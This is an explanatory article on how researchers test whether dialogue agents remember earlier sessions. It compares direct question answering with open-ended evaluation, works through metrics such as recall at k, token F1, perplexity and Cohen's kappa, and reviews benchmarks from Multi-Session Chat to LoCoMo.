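# Testing whether dialogue agents remember across sessions: question answering compared with open-ended evaluation

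## What is cross-session memory, and what can a test of it observe?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that continues a given text. People return to the same agent over weeks and years. Each continuous conversation is a session, and sessions are hours, days or months apart. A user's earlier sessions with an agent make up their history. Cross-session memory is the ability to use in one session what the user or agent said in an earlier one.

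Researchers test this ability in two main ways. In direct QA (question answering), they ask the agent an explicit factual question about the conversation history and compare its reply with a known answer. In open-ended evaluation, they judge an ordinary conversational reply, which could acceptably vary in both wording and content. The same agent can do well on one test and badly on the other, largely because of where the memory is stored.

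### Why the model itself retains nothing

Training sets a language model's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the places where a deployed system can hold information. Parametric memory is what the weights encode from the training data. Contextual memory is the text in the current prompt, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and databases that the product keeps outside the model and copies selectively into prompts. A remark that a user makes in March does not enter the weights, and it is no longer in the prompt once that session ends. For the agent to use the remark in June, software must have stored the text and must copy it into the new prompt.

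The interfaces that companies offer to programmers make this visible. By default, a program that uses Claude has to send the full conversation with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. So even within one session, the model appears to remember the previous turn because software sends it the transcript again. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless", though OpenAI offers stored conversation objects that a program can pick up again in a later session. Storing a conversation on the company's servers does not put it in the model. When a program links a new response to an earlier one, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, as one would expect if the model has to process them again.

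A longer prompt doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a single request can use, and *CALMem* (2026) points out that a window of two million tokens still provides no memory of yesterday's session. Something has to put that session into the prompt. Researchers call a model that receives the whole history in its prompt, with no other memory mechanism, a full-context baseline. This approach works until the history outgrows the window, and it is expensive because the model processes the whole history again on every turn. *CALMem* estimates that fetching only the relevant part, around 750 tokens per turn, can cost one to two orders of magnitude less.

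A memory system is software that stores parts of the conversation history, finds relevant parts later and gives them to the language model. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory system runs a background process that synthesises a memory from past chats. Later chats draw on this memory, and users can review and correct a summary of it. The original 2024 version wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong signals, such as an explicit instruction to remember something. ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, according to OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*

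### One nut allergy, from March to June

Suppose that in March a user asks an agent to suggest snacks for a hike and mentions in passing that she is allergic to nuts. Several dozen sessions about other things follow. In June she opens a new session and asks for a recipe for her birthday cake.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chat assistants, divides a memory system's work into indexing, retrieval and reading. It treats the memory as a large collection of key-value pairs. The value is the text that the system keeps, and the key is what a later search compares with the user's request.

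Indexing turns the March session into such pairs. The designer chooses whether a value holds the entire hiking conversation, a single round (one message from the user and the agent's answer), or a short extracted statement such as "The user is allergic to nuts." If the system keeps the whole session, both the search and the model have to find the allergy within a long exchange about trail food and weather. An extracted statement makes the allergy easy to find, provided that the extracting program captured it. A program that reduced the session to "The user is planning a hike" would have lost the allergy permanently. The key can be the value itself, or the designer can add summaries, key phrases or dates so the search has more to match. Many systems convert each key into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

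In June, the system forms a query, often just the user's new message, compares it with the keys and retrieves the *k* best matches, where the designer sets *k*. The cake request is closer in wording and topic to an April session about baking bread, or a May session about a friend's party, than to the March conversation about hiking snacks. With *k* set to 5, the allergy could easily rank sixth and not be retrieved. If the user had asked "What am I allergic to?", the same search over the same store would probably have ranked the March passage first. The cake request is a cue, meaning that it makes an earlier memory relevant without asking for it, and a cue gives the search much less information than a question does.

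In the reading stage, the language model receives the retrieved items and the June message, then writes its reply. Even with perfect retrieval, the reply can be poor. For example, the model may suggest almond flour even though the prompt includes the line about the allergy, among four irrelevant items.

### Three points of observation

A tester can check whether the March passage is among the retrieved items before the model writes anything. This requires a system that exposes its search results and labelled evidence, meaning that somebody has marked which turns or sessions contain what the task requires. The check measures retrieval precisely but doesn't test how the model uses what was retrieved, so a system that retrieves the allergy and then recommends a walnut cake still passes.

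Asking directly is simpler. The tester opens a new session, types "Do I have any food allergies?" and compares the response with the known answer. A correct answer is decent evidence that the fact survived indexing, retrieval and reading, at least when the agent could not have guessed it. A wrong answer does not show which of these steps failed. The question also gives the agent help that the user in June does not. It names the topic, which helps the search, and it makes clear that the user wants something from the past, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

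The last option is to request the cake and examine the recipe. OpenAI describes a similar check in *Dreaming*. A user who has once mentioned being vegetarian asks for meal suggestions, and the evaluation checks whether they are vegetarian-friendly. This test is closest to what users care about, but it is the hardest to score. Acceptable replies include a nut-free recipe, a recipe with almonds and a suggested substitute, and a reply that first asks how severe the allergy is. An agent with no memory would often suggest a plain vanilla sponge, which contains no nuts, and the tester would wrongly credit it with remembering. To rule this out, the tester can send the same request to the agent without the history and compare the replies, or choose a request for which the default reply would be wrong, such as carrot cake, which commonly contains walnuts.

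Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent's answers to direct questions and its ordinary replies lead to the same conclusion about its memory. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate recalling information when asked from using it in conversation.

### How testers turn observations into numbers

For retrieval, the usual measure is recall at *k*, the share of the evidence that appears among the *k* highest-ranked items:

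recall at *k* = (evidence items among the top *k*) ÷ (all evidence items)

Suppose the user also said in May that her brother, who is coming to the party, does not eat eggs. Choosing a safe cake now requires two pieces of evidence. If the system returns five items and only the March passage is among them, recall at 5 is 1/2 = 0.5. If the May passage is eighth, recall at 10 is 2/2 = 1. Raising *k* can never lower recall, so a system can improve its score by returning more text, but this gives the model a longer and noisier prompt. *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio, without the cut-off at *k*, as a reward for training a model to pick out evidence.

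For answers to direct questions, many evaluations count shared words. *SQuAD* (2016), a data set of reading-comprehension questions, set out the procedure: ignore punctuation and articles, treat the reply and the known answer as unordered bags of tokens, and measure the overlap. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's tokens that also occur in the known answer. Recall (R) is the share of the known answer's tokens that also occur in the reply, which has nothing to do with recall at *k* despite the name. Token-level F1 is their harmonic mean, in the form that *MGRetrieval* (2026) applies to questions about long conversations:

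F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Where a question has several acceptable answers, the evaluation takes the best match, and it then averages over all questions.

If the known answer is "allergic to nuts", the reply "You are allergic to nuts" shares three of its five tokens with it, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/3 and F1 is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The reply "You are not allergic to nuts" is false and dangerous, but its F1 is only 0.08 lower, at 0.67 (precision 3/6, recall 3/3). "You can't eat almonds, walnuts or peanuts" shares no token with the known answer and scores 0. Even human answers in *SQuAD* reached an F1 of only 86.8% against other humans' answers, mostly because one person included a non-essential phrase that another left out. Token F1 is easy to compute and anyone can reproduce it exactly, but small differences in it may reflect phrasing rather than memory.

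An LLM judge avoids some of this. It is a second language model that receives the reply and the known answer and decides whether the reply is correct. In the set-up of *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the judge marks each reply 1 or 0, checking that it contains the correct information and introduces no errors. Accuracy under an LLM judge is then the average mark over *n* questions:

judged accuracy = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) ÷ *n*, where each j is 1 or 0

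For the three replies above, a sensible judge would mark the plain statement 1, the denial 0 and the list of forbidden nuts 1. Judged accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67, while the average F1 of the same replies is 0.47. The list also moves from last place under F1 to joint first. But a strict judge could mark the list 0 because it names three foods and never mentions an allergy, so judged accuracy depends on the judging model and its instructions. With different instructions, a judge can also mark an ordinary reply, for instance by checking whether the cake recipe avoids nuts.

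Perplexity takes a different route, because it needs no reply from the agent at all. The tester takes a reply that already exists, typically one that a person wrote, and computes how probable the model finds it, token by token. For a text W of *n* tokens, the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it as the inverse probability of the text, normalised for length:

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/*n*)

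Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty. Suppose the human reply contains the phrase "a nut-free sponge cake", treated as four tokens. Without the March passage in the prompt, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4) = 5.6. With the passage in the prompt, the probability of "nut-free" rises to 0.16 and the others do not change, so the product is 0.016 and the perplexity falls to 2.8.

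Memory has halved the perplexity of this phrase only because the phrase is so short. If the reply ran to a hundred tokens and "nut-free" were still the only one to benefit, the same sixteenfold gain would lower the perplexity by less than 3%. Most words in most replies do not depend on the history, so perplexity over whole dialogues is a rather insensitive measure of memory. Comparisons between models also require identical vocabularies, and *N-gram Language Models* cautions that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on the task the model is meant for.

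Once people or LLM judges decide whether a reply shows memory, the reliability of their decisions becomes a question of its own. The raw rate of agreement between two raters is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because raters who hardly look at the replies will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed rate of agreement and pₑ as the rate that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

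κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 cake replies takes the allergy into account. Both say yes to 44, both say no to 44, and they disagree on 12, with each rater saying yes to 6 of those. They agree on 88%. Each says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.88 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.76. Suppose instead that the agent ignores the allergy in most replies, so both raters say no to 84, both say yes to 4, and they again split evenly on 12. They still agree on 88%, but each now says no 90% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ falls to (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

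Testers use the same formula to compare an LLM judge with a human. Sumida and colleagues report a kappa of 0.57 for human raters judging whether an ordinary reply shows memory of what the user referred to, and 0.70 for narrower judgements made question by question.

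## How was memory judged when whole dialogues were scored?

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers mostly judged whether a chat agent remembered earlier sessions by looking at its ordinary replies. They compared the replies with what a person had written at the same point in the conversation, or asked people to chat with the agent and rate it. The models were small by current standards, and some could read only the last few turns. But the scoring problems researchers ran into have little to do with model size, so they would arise with today's models too.

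### Multi-Session Chat

Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, released Multi-Session Chat because they knew of no public data set for studying conversations that resume after a break. They hired online crowdworkers and gave each a persona, a few sentences describing a character to play. The first session came from an existing data set in which two strangers get to know each other. For each later session, two workers played the same characters and caught up as if one to seven hours, or one to seven days, had passed. Each session has at most 14 messages. The training conversations have three or four sessions, and the roughly 1,000 conversations for validation and testing have five.

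No such time actually passed, and the workers in session 3 were not necessarily the ones from session 2, because keeping the same pair together for weeks was not feasible. Other workers summarised each session as a list of points about each character, and the next pair relied mainly on these summaries. So the human "memory" in the data set is largely notes that somebody else wrote. The data can show whether an agent uses a history roughly as a person with good notes would, but not what people spontaneously bring up with a friend after a week.

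Xu and colleagues reported an average context of 1,614 tokens. A current full-context baseline could easily process that much, but BlenderBot, the Facebook chat model they started from, processed only the last 128 tokens.

### Why the history barely moved the average

The automatic measure was perplexity, computed on the messages that the crowdworkers had written. Xu and colleagues extended BlenderBot's input to 1,024 tokens and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Multi-Session Chat, with different material from the earlier sessions in the prompt. Lower numbers are better:

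| Earlier material in the prompt | Session 2, all turns | Session 2, opening | Session 5, all turns | Session 5, opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46 | 9.96 | 9.30 | 10.46 |
| Earlier dialogue | 9.18 | 7.55 | 9.08 | 7.94 |
| Summaries by people | 9.04 | 6.98 | 8.96 | 7.77 |
| Summaries by a model | 9.11 | 7.44 | 9.00 | 7.81 |

Giving the model the earlier dialogue lowers its perplexity by only 3% over all turns of session 2, from 9.46 to 9.18, but by 24% on the session's opening message, from 9.96 to 7.55. In an opening message, one speaker tries to re-engage the other after a break, often by asking about something they discussed before. A few turns later, a good reply depends mainly on what the other person has just written, so a model without the history can predict it nearly as well.

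A rough calculation shows how much of the gain comes from the openings. Perplexity is based on the average log probability per token, so gains add up in logarithms. Session 2 has 11.8 messages on average in the validation data, so the opening makes up about 8.5% of it, assuming that openings are about as long as other messages. Then:

gain over the whole session = ln(9.46 ÷ 9.18) = 0.030

part due to the opening = 0.085 × ln(9.96 ÷ 7.55) = 0.085 × 0.277 = 0.024

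On that assumption, a single message produces more than three quarters of the gain. The history lowers perplexity by less than 1% on the other ten or eleven messages. This dilution problem arises because memory matters at few turns, so an average over all turns hides most of its effect. A large improvement in memory can then look smaller than the effect of slightly better training.

Later work on long documents found the same imbalance token by token. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, computed how much each token gains from distant text:

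gain = log P(token | full context) − log P(token | last *K* tokens)

where *K* is small, for example 64. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2, which means that the full context made them more than seven times as probable. Ordinary perplexity showed almost no correlation with how well different models did on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks. When Fang and colleagues computed perplexity only on tokens with a large gain, leaving out those that stayed hard to predict even with the full context, the correlation was −0.96, so lower perplexity went with better performance. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, found that 75–80% of the next-token predictions they sampled from long documents needed at most the last 96 tokens. They sampled only tokens that the model already predicted correctly and confidently, so the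 share for all tokens may be different. Neither percentage transfers directly to chats with a week's break in the middle, but I would be surprised if casual conversation depended more on distant text than government reports do.

Reporting the openings separately was a sensible but rough remedy, because some openings are only greetings, and a reply in the middle of a session may depend entirely on something said a month earlier.

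Summaries written by people had an advantage at the session 2 opening, because the workers who wrote those openings had the same summaries in front of them and were likely to mention what was in them. These summaries scored 6.98 in the table, against 7.55 for the full dialogue (lower is better), but that gap is weak evidence that a summary is the better form of memory. Summaries written by a model, which the workers never saw, scored 7.44, only slightly better than the dialogue.

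### Rating the fifth session

For the human evaluation, a crowdworker played one of the personas and chatted with a model as if the two were meeting for the fifth time, with a summary of the previous four sessions at hand. After each of the model's messages, the worker ticked boxes to record whether it referred to the model's own earlier topics, whether it referred to the worker's, whether it raised a new topic, and whether it was engaging. After 15 messages, the worker gave the model a final score out of 5.

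BlenderBot referred to its partner's earlier topics in 14.5% of its replies and got a final score of 3.14. A fine-tuned version with a memory system summarised the conversation as it went along and retrieved relevant summaries before replying. It referred to earlier topics in 33.8% of its replies and got a final score of 3.65. The share of engaging replies was 62.1%, compared with 53.0% for BlenderBot.

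These two systems differ in more than memory, because BlenderBot had never trained on Multi-Session Chat. Xu and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned model that read only 128 tokens. Its input included at most the end of an earlier session, and after a few turns it included none of it. The model nevertheless reached 21.8% and 3.29. References to the partner's topics had increased by 19.3 points, so 7.3 of those points came with almost no access to the history. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to ask the questions people ask when they catch up, some of which will happen to touch on an earlier topic. The worker could also raise an old topic, and might then mark the model as having referred to it when the model had simply gone along. Perplexity on the test set's session openings follows the same pattern. It improved from 12.92 for BlenderBot to 7.87 for the best memory system, and fine-tuning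 with the 128-token limit accounts for almost 80% of that improvement.

The comparison with a fine-tuned model that read 1,024 tokens is fairer. References to the partner's topics rose from 22.5% to 33.8% of replies, decent evidence that the memory system changed what the model talked about. The final score rose only from 3.47 to 3.65, on roughly 80 conversations per model, and the published significance tests compare each system only with BlenderBot. The score also doesn't closely follow the frequency of references. Another version of the summary memory got the highest score, 3.68, with references in only 26.4% of its replies. A final score for engagingness also reflects fluency, curiosity and good manners, and the published categories record whether a reply referred to an earlier topic but not whether the reference was correct.

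### Ratings of memory itself

A memory can also be accurate when the system stores it but wrong when the system uses it. *Keep Me Updated!* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) built a Korean data set around such changes, with conversations about a user's health, sleep, meals and family. After each session, the system summarises what it learned about the user. A classifier then compares each new sentence with each stored one and decides whether to keep the old one, the new one, both or neither. If the memory contains "Had sore throat" and the new summary includes that the throat has recovered, the system deletes both because there is nothing left to follow up.

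Crowdworkers chatted with a randomly chosen version of the system for five sessions, imagining a gap of one to two weeks between them. After every session they rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with five statements:

- Coherence: the chatbot understood the context and gave coherent responses.
- Consistency: it stayed consistent throughout the conversation.
- Engagingness: the worker would like to chat with it for longer.
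- Humanness: it sounded like a human.
- Memorability: it remembered what the worker had said before.

One version had no memory, one only ever added to its memory, and one also updated it. The average ratings were:

| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Engagingness | Humanness | Memorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 71.8 | 94.5 | 54.7 | 81.4 | 36.4 |
| Accumulated memory | 73.9 | 96.1 | 55.0 | 82.7 | 50.3 |
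| Updated memory | 76.0 | 95.9 | 58.4 | 84.4 | 56.6 |

This design isolates memory much better than the comparison with BlenderBot. The accumulating and updating versions share the same components and differ only in what they do with old sentences, so fine-tuning cannot explain the gap between them. The raters had also supplied the facts in earlier sessions, so they could recognise them. The updating version's lead in memorability was statistically significant, but the differences in coherence and consistency were not.

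The memorability rating is still an impression of a whole session, and it combines different failures. Bae and colleagues also report scores standardised for each rater's habits. By session 5, the accumulating version's memorability had fallen to −0.67, below the −0.23 of session 1, when no version had any earlier session to remember. They attribute this to the chatbot bringing up things that are no longer true, which makes it seem forgetful. But a chatbot that asks about a long-healed sore throat has stored and retrieved the user's words correctly and only failed to update them. An engineer cannot tell from the rating whether the fault lies in storage and retrieval or in updating.

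Memorability also correlated with engagingness, at 0.68. This could be because good memory makes a chatbot more engaging, or because raters who enjoy a conversation rate everything about it higher.

Dilution was worst in the automatic scores, where averaging over all turns hid the benefit of the dialogue history. When Bae and colleagues gave the model the full text of earlier sessions, its perplexity over all turns of session 2 rose slightly, from 4.02 to 4.06. On the turns that annotators had marked as explicitly using memory, which made up 22.4% of the test set, perplexity fell from 6.66 to 4.25.

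### DuLeMon and Conversation Chronicles

In *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory*, Xu, Gou and colleagues at Baidu (2022) avoided having to collect many sessions. In part of their Chinese data set, DuLeMon, the worker playing the chatbot starts with some facts about the user, as if from earlier chats, and annotators label the facts that each reply draws on. The researchers used these labels to test retrieval separately, and recall at 5 was 0.83. For the human evaluation, each system chatted with a simulated user for ten episodes of four sessions, and raters scored its replies from 0 to 2. Consistency with the facts in the history was 0.13 for the original model, 0.40 after fine-tuning, and 0.87 with both fine-tuning and a memory system. Coherence hardly changed (1.70, 1.59 and 1.67). Testing the fine-tuned model without memory was useful because it showed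 that fine-tuning accounted for a little over a third of the gain in consistency, though ten episodes per system is a small sample.

Ratings with the same name are not comparable across these studies. A chatbot without memory scored 94.5 out of 100 for consistency in the Korean study and 0.13 out of 2 in the Chinese one. The Korean raters judged whether the chatbot was consistent throughout the conversation, and a chatbot that never mentions the past has few chances to contradict it. The Chinese raters judged consistency with the persona in the history, and apparently gave low scores to replies that made no use of it.

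For *Conversation Chronicles*, Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) had ChatGPT write 200,000 conversations of five sessions each, with gaps from a few hours to a couple of years and ten kinds of relationship, such as classmates or patient and doctor. Raters gave their model, ReBot, 4.14 out of 5 for memorability, 4.78 for engagingness and 4.74 for humanness. The memorability score is hard to interpret because ReBot wrote both sides of the conversations, so the raters could not check whether it remembered facts they had told it, and they did not score a version without memory. Jang and colleagues also compared ReBot with a Multi-Session Chat model in 50 live chats each. ReBot did better, but the two models differ in size, training data and the information they receive about the relationship.

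### One reference reply, many acceptable ones

Jang and colleagues relied on human ratings because they doubted that word-overlap metrics suit open conversation. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of a reply's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference, which here is the reply a person wrote. ROUGE, a summarisation metric, is similar. Word overlap is less suited to dialogue than to translation because good replies to the same message can be about different topics, whereas translations of the same sentence tend to share words.

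Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The human reply declines and proposes something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. To see how common such failures are, they had volunteers rate 100 replies from each of two data sets. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for the best version of BLEU and 0.12 for ROUGE, while the ratings from two halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.95. On technical support chats, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

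Memory makes this worse because an agent with a long history has many things it could bring up. Suppose a woman has told an agent about her new job and her sick dog. In the next session, the reference reply asks about the dog, but the agent asks about the job. The agent has remembered just as well, but it scores close to zero. Perplexity has the same weakness, because a model that gives the question about the job a high probability will give the one about the dog a low probability. Even the results on session openings therefore partly measure whether the model favors the same memory the human writer picked.

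The automatic metrics can also contradict each other where memory matters most. On the marked turns of session 2 in *Keep Me Updated!*, which depend on the history, including the full text of earlier sessions improved perplexity substantially, as described above, but lowered F1 against the reference from 0.361 to 0.339. From F1 alone, Bae and colleagues would have had to conclude that the history did harm on these turns.

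Researchers kept using these metrics anyway, usually alongside human ratings. *UniMC* (2023), a system tested on DuLeMon, reports perplexity, BLEU and F1 against human-written references, and the designers of LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark, criticised the practice. One remedy is to collect several references per turn. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) did this for a set of everyday conversations and found that several metrics then agreed better with human judgement. Liu and colleagues had doubted that adding references could make word overlap work, because it would take too many to match every reasonable reply. They suggested metrics that take the conversation into account, possibly a model trained to score replies, an idea close to today's LLM judges. Extra references also take more work to collect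 for long histories, because each new writer of a fifth-session reply has to read up on four sessions first, and may then mention yet another memory.

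## Why did benchmarks turn to questions with known answers?

A direct question avoids this problem with overlap scores. If the woman with the new job and the sick dog asks "Which of my pets was ill?", the only right answer is the dog, so a reply about her job is wrong.

### The case for asking outright

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, which introduced LoCoMo, now the usual benchmark for memory systems. They objected that earlier studies scored long conversations by word overlap or for qualities such as consistency and empathy, none of which directly tests whether a model has understood a long history. The objection is fair, because an agent can comfort someone about a sick dog using only the current message, and even the Korean chatbot without any memory scored highly for consistency.

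Benchmark designers argued that an agent must recall the past correctly before it can use it in a reply, so a test should examine recall directly. An agent that cannot name a user's nut allergy when she asks about it will rarely leave out nuts when she asks for a cake, because the direct question makes the allergy easier to find. Low scores on direct questions therefore suggest that ordinary replies will be poor too. Drawing the opposite conclusion from high scores requires a further assumption, that agents use what they can recall. This assumption mattered little in early 2024, because models were scoring less than half as high as humans.

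Wu and colleagues later described the move to question answering as a way to evaluate memory accuracy more precisely. It is more precise partly because every question depends on the history, so easy turns don't dilute the result. A known answer also makes it easier for judges to agree. In LongMemEval, the LLM judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. That rate isn't corrected for chance agreement, as a kappa would be, but a short factual answer is still easier to judge than an ordinary reply.

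Cost was another reason. A tester can put the same questions about the same history to every system and score the answers automatically, whereas crowdworkers have to hold new five-session chats with each new system. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), who built *MemSim*, a simulator that generates user messages and questions about them, attributed the lack of an objective, automatic evaluation of memory largely to the difficulty of constructing reliable questions and answers.

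### The first question sets

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions in *MemoryBank* to test their own memory system. ChatGPT played 15 users with different personalities and generated ten days of conversations for them. The researchers then wrote 194 "probing questions" by hand, half in English and half in Chinese. Human annotators judged whether the system had retrieved the relevant memory (0 or 1) and whether its answer was correct and coherent (0, 0.5 or 1 for each).

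Separate scores for retrieval and correctness showed that the versions built on two smaller open models, ChatGLM and BELLE, went wrong mostly after retrieval. A memorability rating would have hidden this. On the English questions, these two versions retrieved the right memory slightly more often than the version built on ChatGPT (0.809 and 0.814, compared with 0.763), but they averaged only 0.438 and 0.479 for correctness, compared with 0.716 for the ChatGPT version.

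The numbers are less useful for judging how much the memory system helped, since all three versions had it. Some answers may also have been guessable. In the example Zhong and colleagues give, a user asks which ways of relieving stress the agent recommended a week earlier, and the answer is exercise, music, reading and talking to friends. A chatbot with no memory might well have produced the same list.

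*PerLTQA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) increased the scale to 8,593 questions. ChatGPT generated, in order, profiles of fictional characters, their social relationships, events in their lives, 3,409 dialogues about those events, and questions and answers about all of this. A language model scored each question-answer pair from 0 to 10. The researchers accepted pairs that scored 10, reviewed those that scored 7 to 9, and discarded those that scored below 6.

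Answers in PerLTQA average 27 words, too long for a simple comparison with the reply. Du and colleagues therefore marked "memory anchors", the fragments of each answer that carry the remembered information, for 30 of the characters. One of their measures is the share of anchors that the reply reproduces, averaged over *N* questions:

anchor score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (anchors found in the reply ÷ anchors in the answer)

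A reply that contains two of three anchors scores 0.67, regardless of how the rest is worded. But the matching is exact, so a paraphrased anchor counts as missing. PerLTQA also treats conversational memory broadly, because many of its answers come from a character's profile or a narrated event rather than from dialogue.

*DialSim* (Kim, Chay and colleagues, 2024) kept more of the conversational setting. The agent plays a character in a TV show, and other characters ask it unannounced questions as the script proceeds. In the original version, it had to answer within a time limit. Existing scripts provide long dialogues between several speakers with little work, but a model may already know the answers from text about the show in its training data. The later version specifies that the agent may use only the dialogue history and should recognise when it lacks the information to answer.

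### How Maharana and colleagues built LoCoMo

In LoCoMo's conversations, language models play two people talking to each other rather than a user and an assistant. Each speaker starts with a persona and a temporal event graph, a dated timeline of life events with links from causes to effects. A knee injury in February might lead to a cancelled race in April and a new interest in swimming in May.

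The two models then chat over multiple sessions. Each has a memory module that retrieves relevant parts of the earlier conversation, and each can share images and react to those it receives. Human annotators then edit the conversations to remove contradictions between sessions and departures from the event graphs. The speakers' memory in LoCoMo is therefore the output of a memory system, edited by people, whereas in Multi-Session Chat it consisted largely of other people's notes.

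The questions fall into five types. The examples below are invented, and the counts are those of the data set that later researchers use:

| Type | What it requires | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | A fact from one session | What is Ana's dog called? | 841 |
| Multi-hop | Facts from several sessions | Which sports has Ana tried? | 282 |
| Temporal | Dates or the order of events | Did Ana move before she changed jobs? | 321 |
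| Open-domain | The conversation plus general knowledge | Would Ana enjoy a week in the Alps? | 96 |
| Adversarial | Noticing that the history has no answer | What is Ben's dog called? (Ben has none.) | 446 |

For the first four types, the score is token-level F1 against the known answer. The history does not contain the answers to adversarial questions, so the correct behaviour is abstention, or declining to answer. A reply scores 1 if it says that no information is available and 0 if it offers an answer.

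Annotators also marked the turns that contain the evidence for each question. This lets a tester check retrieval separately, or skip it by giving the model only those turns. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, has a *LoCoMo* adapter that can supply either the full history or only the evidence turns.

### The scores of early 2024

People reached an F1 of 87.9. GPT-4-turbo scored 32.1, and GPT-3.5-turbo-16K, an older and weaker model, scored 37.8. The weaker model scored higher because it could process the whole conversation, while Maharana and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo only about the last 4,000 tokens. Conversations averaged 9,000 tokens, so GPT-4-turbo received less than half of a typical one.

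The order reversed on adversarial questions, where GPT-3.5-turbo-16K scored 2.1 and GPT-4-turbo scored 70.2. Maharana and colleagues took the low score as a sign that models with long contexts hallucinate. For example, a model asked for the name of one speaker's dog gives the name of the other speaker's dog. The high score is harder to interpret. GPT-4-turbo may have been more careful, but it was also missing most of the conversation, and a model without the relevant text will often say truthfully that it cannot find the answer. Because the two models differ in both ability and context length, the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

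On the project page, Maharana and colleagues report that models scored 56% lower than people overall and 73% lower in temporal reasoning, in relative terms rather than percentage points. They also found that retrieval worked particularly well when the memory system first turned the dialogue into a database of short statements about each speaker. These results come from models that are now almost three years old. The scores explain why the benchmark looked hard enough to be worth adopting, but they do not show how a current model would do.

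### Summaries and pictures

Question answering was one of three tasks. In event summarisation, the model reads the conversation and lists what happened in each speaker's life. Since the events existed before the conversation did, the event graph supplies the known answer. Maharana and colleagues used ROUGE, but they also broke the model's summary and the reference down into single facts and compared those:

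factual precision = (summary facts that the reference supports) ÷ (all facts in the summary)

factual recall = (reference facts that the summary contains) ÷ (all facts in the reference)

A summary that reports the knee injury and the swimming, omits the cancelled race and invents a wedding has a precision and recall of 2/3. Long-context models also hallucinated on this task, and their summaries were unreliable even though the models could read the whole conversation. Unlike most isolated questions, the task tests whether a model can work out which of several hundred turns mattered, and how one event led to another, without a question to guide it.

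The third task, multimodal dialogue generation, is the closest to ordinary conversation. MiniGPT-5, a model that produces both text and images, writes the next turn of the dialogue. The main measure, MM-Relevance, compares the generated turn with the actual one, allowing for similarity between text and images. Scores fell as the history grew longer, but retrieving short statements about the speakers reduced the drop.

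The decline could mean that memory fails over distance. But MM-Relevance compares the output with one reference turn, so it has the same problem as the job and dog example, and this problem gets worse as the history grows. Some of the decline could come from that. LoCoMo thus included an open-ended test from the start, but the test had the same weakness that its designers had criticised in earlier work.

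### Two data sets with one name

The February 2024 preprint describes 50 conversations of up to 35 sessions, averaging 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. The data set that researchers now download has ten conversations. praeclarumjj3 (2024) asked for the question-answer pairs on GitHub, in *Evaluation Benchmark Details*, and Maharana eventually replied that the team had kept only the longest conversations for the version published at the ACL conference. *AMA* (2026) reports that those ten average 27.2 sessions, 21.6 turns per session and about 16,600 tokens.

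Maharana also announced an update of the preprint, but its public record lists only the original version. Many later papers have copied their description from that original version. *Hindsight is 20/20* describes 50 conversations of 9,209 tokens and calls them human-human, although language models wrote both sides. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) combines the two versions, reporting 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, which would make about 10,000 questions. The figure of 200 fits only the released set, which has 1,986 questions on ten conversations, or about 199 each.

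Some studies also confuse the question types. The released file identifies the types by number instead of name, and the numbers do not follow the order in the benchmark paper. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) compares the two orders. Category 1 contains the multi-hop questions, but a reader going by the benchmark paper would take them for single-hop. *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) reports that existing studies have mixed up the types, and gives the same correction. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) still makes the mistake, listing 841 open-domain and 96 multi-hop questions where other papers list 841 single-hop and 96 open-domain. A "multi-hop" score can therefore refer to 282 questions in one paper and 96 different ones in another.

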